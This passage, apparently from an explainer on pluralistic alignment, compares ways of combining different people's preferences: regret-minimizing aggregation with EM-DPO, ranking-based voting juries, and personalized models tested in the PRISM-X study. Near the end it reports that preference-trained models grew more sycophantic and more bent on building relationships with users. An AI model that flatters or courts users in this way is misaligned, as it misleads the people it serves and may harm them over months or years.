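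Outside information about people's welfare could justify a particular zero. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example are plausibly worse off than the other customers, but that judgment comes from knowing their circumstances, not from their votes.

### The case for minimizing regret

Regret avoids the problem of the constant. Chidambaram and colleagues define type k's regret under a policy π as

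Rₖ(π) = E_πₖ[rₖ] − E_π[rₖ]

where πₖ is the policy trained for type k alone. A constant added to rₖ appears in both terms and cancels. This suits their EM-DPO algorithm, because DPO determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. As a principle, minimizing the largest regret asks no type to give up much more than the others, compared with what it could have had.

Their aggregation algorithm starts by giving each type equal importance vₖ. It then repeats three steps:

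1. It weights each rater by Σₖ vₖγᵢₖ, using the type probabilities γᵢₖ from EM-DPO.
2. It trains a single model for a few batches, using DPO with those weights.
3. It computes each type's regret and sets vₖ in proportion to exp(ηRₖ), where η controls how strongly regret affects importance.

The second step is still a pooled fit. It gives a neglected type more weight but doesn't directly find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the algorithm as a lightweight approximation, since exact optimization would require continually generating new text and keeping every type's model in memory.

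They tested it on the simulated raters from four countries and on the simulated personalities. The table shows the largest regret of any type:

| Method | Four countries | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Single DPO model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Choosing one of the types' models at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with a single model, aggregation cut the largest regret by 46 percent on the country data but by only 17 percent on the personality data. The paper describes the personality regrets as almost halved, which is accurate only in comparison with choosing a model at random. The regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by the learned models, so errors in finding the types affect the measurement as well as the policy.

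A chatbot can also randomize, which changes the answer in the opening example. Tossing a coin between A and C gives the two types 7.5 and 2.5 on average. Each type's regret is then 2.5, lower than B's maximum regret of 4, even though the 20 percent get less from the coin toss than from B.

Regret still depends on the scale of each type's rewards. If we halve the 20 percent's values, their regret under A falls to 2.5 and the rule selects A. If we multiply their values by six, the rule selects C. Choosing by the average has the same weakness, since the choice switches from A to C when we multiply the 20 percent's values by more than four.

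The Bradley–Terry model fixes a scale, but on that scale more careful choices look like stronger preferences, so a careful type gets more influence over both rules. Shirali and colleagues' argument for the average assumes this scale. If each type's rewards could also be multiplied by any positive number, even a weighted sum wouldn't always lead to the same policy.

Voting by ranking does not depend on the constant or scale of each person's rewards. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes fitting a reward model to each person, having a jury of these models rank several candidate replies, and choosing a winner by a voting rule. Adding a constant to a juror's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves that juror's ranking unchanged.

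But votes also don't measure how much people care. In the opening example, A would win any ordinary election, however badly it served the 20 percent, and Nash learning would choose it too. The voting rule matters when jurors disagree. Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had them vote on three questions. Four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries.

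### Serving each person separately

The developer could also give each type its own policy. In the opening example, giving A to the 80 percent and C to the 20 percent raises the average to 9, eliminates regret and leaves nobody below 5. But the developer has to know each person's type. If it misclassified a fifth of each type, the average would be 8, no better than giving everyone A. It would do better to give C only to people whose probability of belonging to the smaller type is above one half.

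To see whether real people benefit from personal models, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants in the PRISM dataset back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which, in conversations on up to four subjects:

- Llama 3.1 8B, without further training.
- The same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' pooled ratings.
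- The same model after a version of DPO that also learned a short code for each participant, as a weighted combination of shared codes.
- A Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating compared with untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untrained | 22.0% | – |
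| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's preferences, and personalized training added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale. That gain was statistically significant, but the personal and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a full conversation. In a hypothetical auction, participants were willing to pay 10 cents more a week for the personal model than for the pooled one.

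The gap may be small partly because the pooled model can predict some preferences from the prompt alone. If people who ask about religion tend to like certain answers, the model can learn that pattern without any information about who is asking. Even the 1.5 points may not come from personal information, because the two models also had different training objectives. Giving some participants another person's code would have tested whether personal information mattered. The poor result for written descriptions comes from small models with simple instructions, and much of it is due to their shorter replies.

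With both kinds of training, the models scored higher on 10-point scales for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), by about 0.5 points, and for trying to build a relationship with the user, by about 0.6. They also wrote longer replies. Participants rewarded all of these traits, but Kirk and colleagues warn that they may harm people over months or years. A model that serves each person's short-term preferences more precisely could make this worse, and so could a pooled model, since nearly everyone may like some flattery. Shirali and colleagues think that on some subjects a shared standard of truth or safety should take priority over individual tastes.

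Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their combined rankings put the four models in the same order as the real participants had. But the simulated users picked the corresponding person's favorite model only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. People's own ratings matched their top-ranked model 69 percent of the time. The simulated users also ranked the model listed first in their instructions as the best in 45 percent of trials, and ranked the model listed last as the best in only 7 percent.

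Reading the real participants' conversations raised the simulated users' accuracy to 40 percent, but it also led them to rank the pooled model slightly above the personal one. Researchers who relied on those rankings would have concluded that personal training made the chatbot slightly worse.
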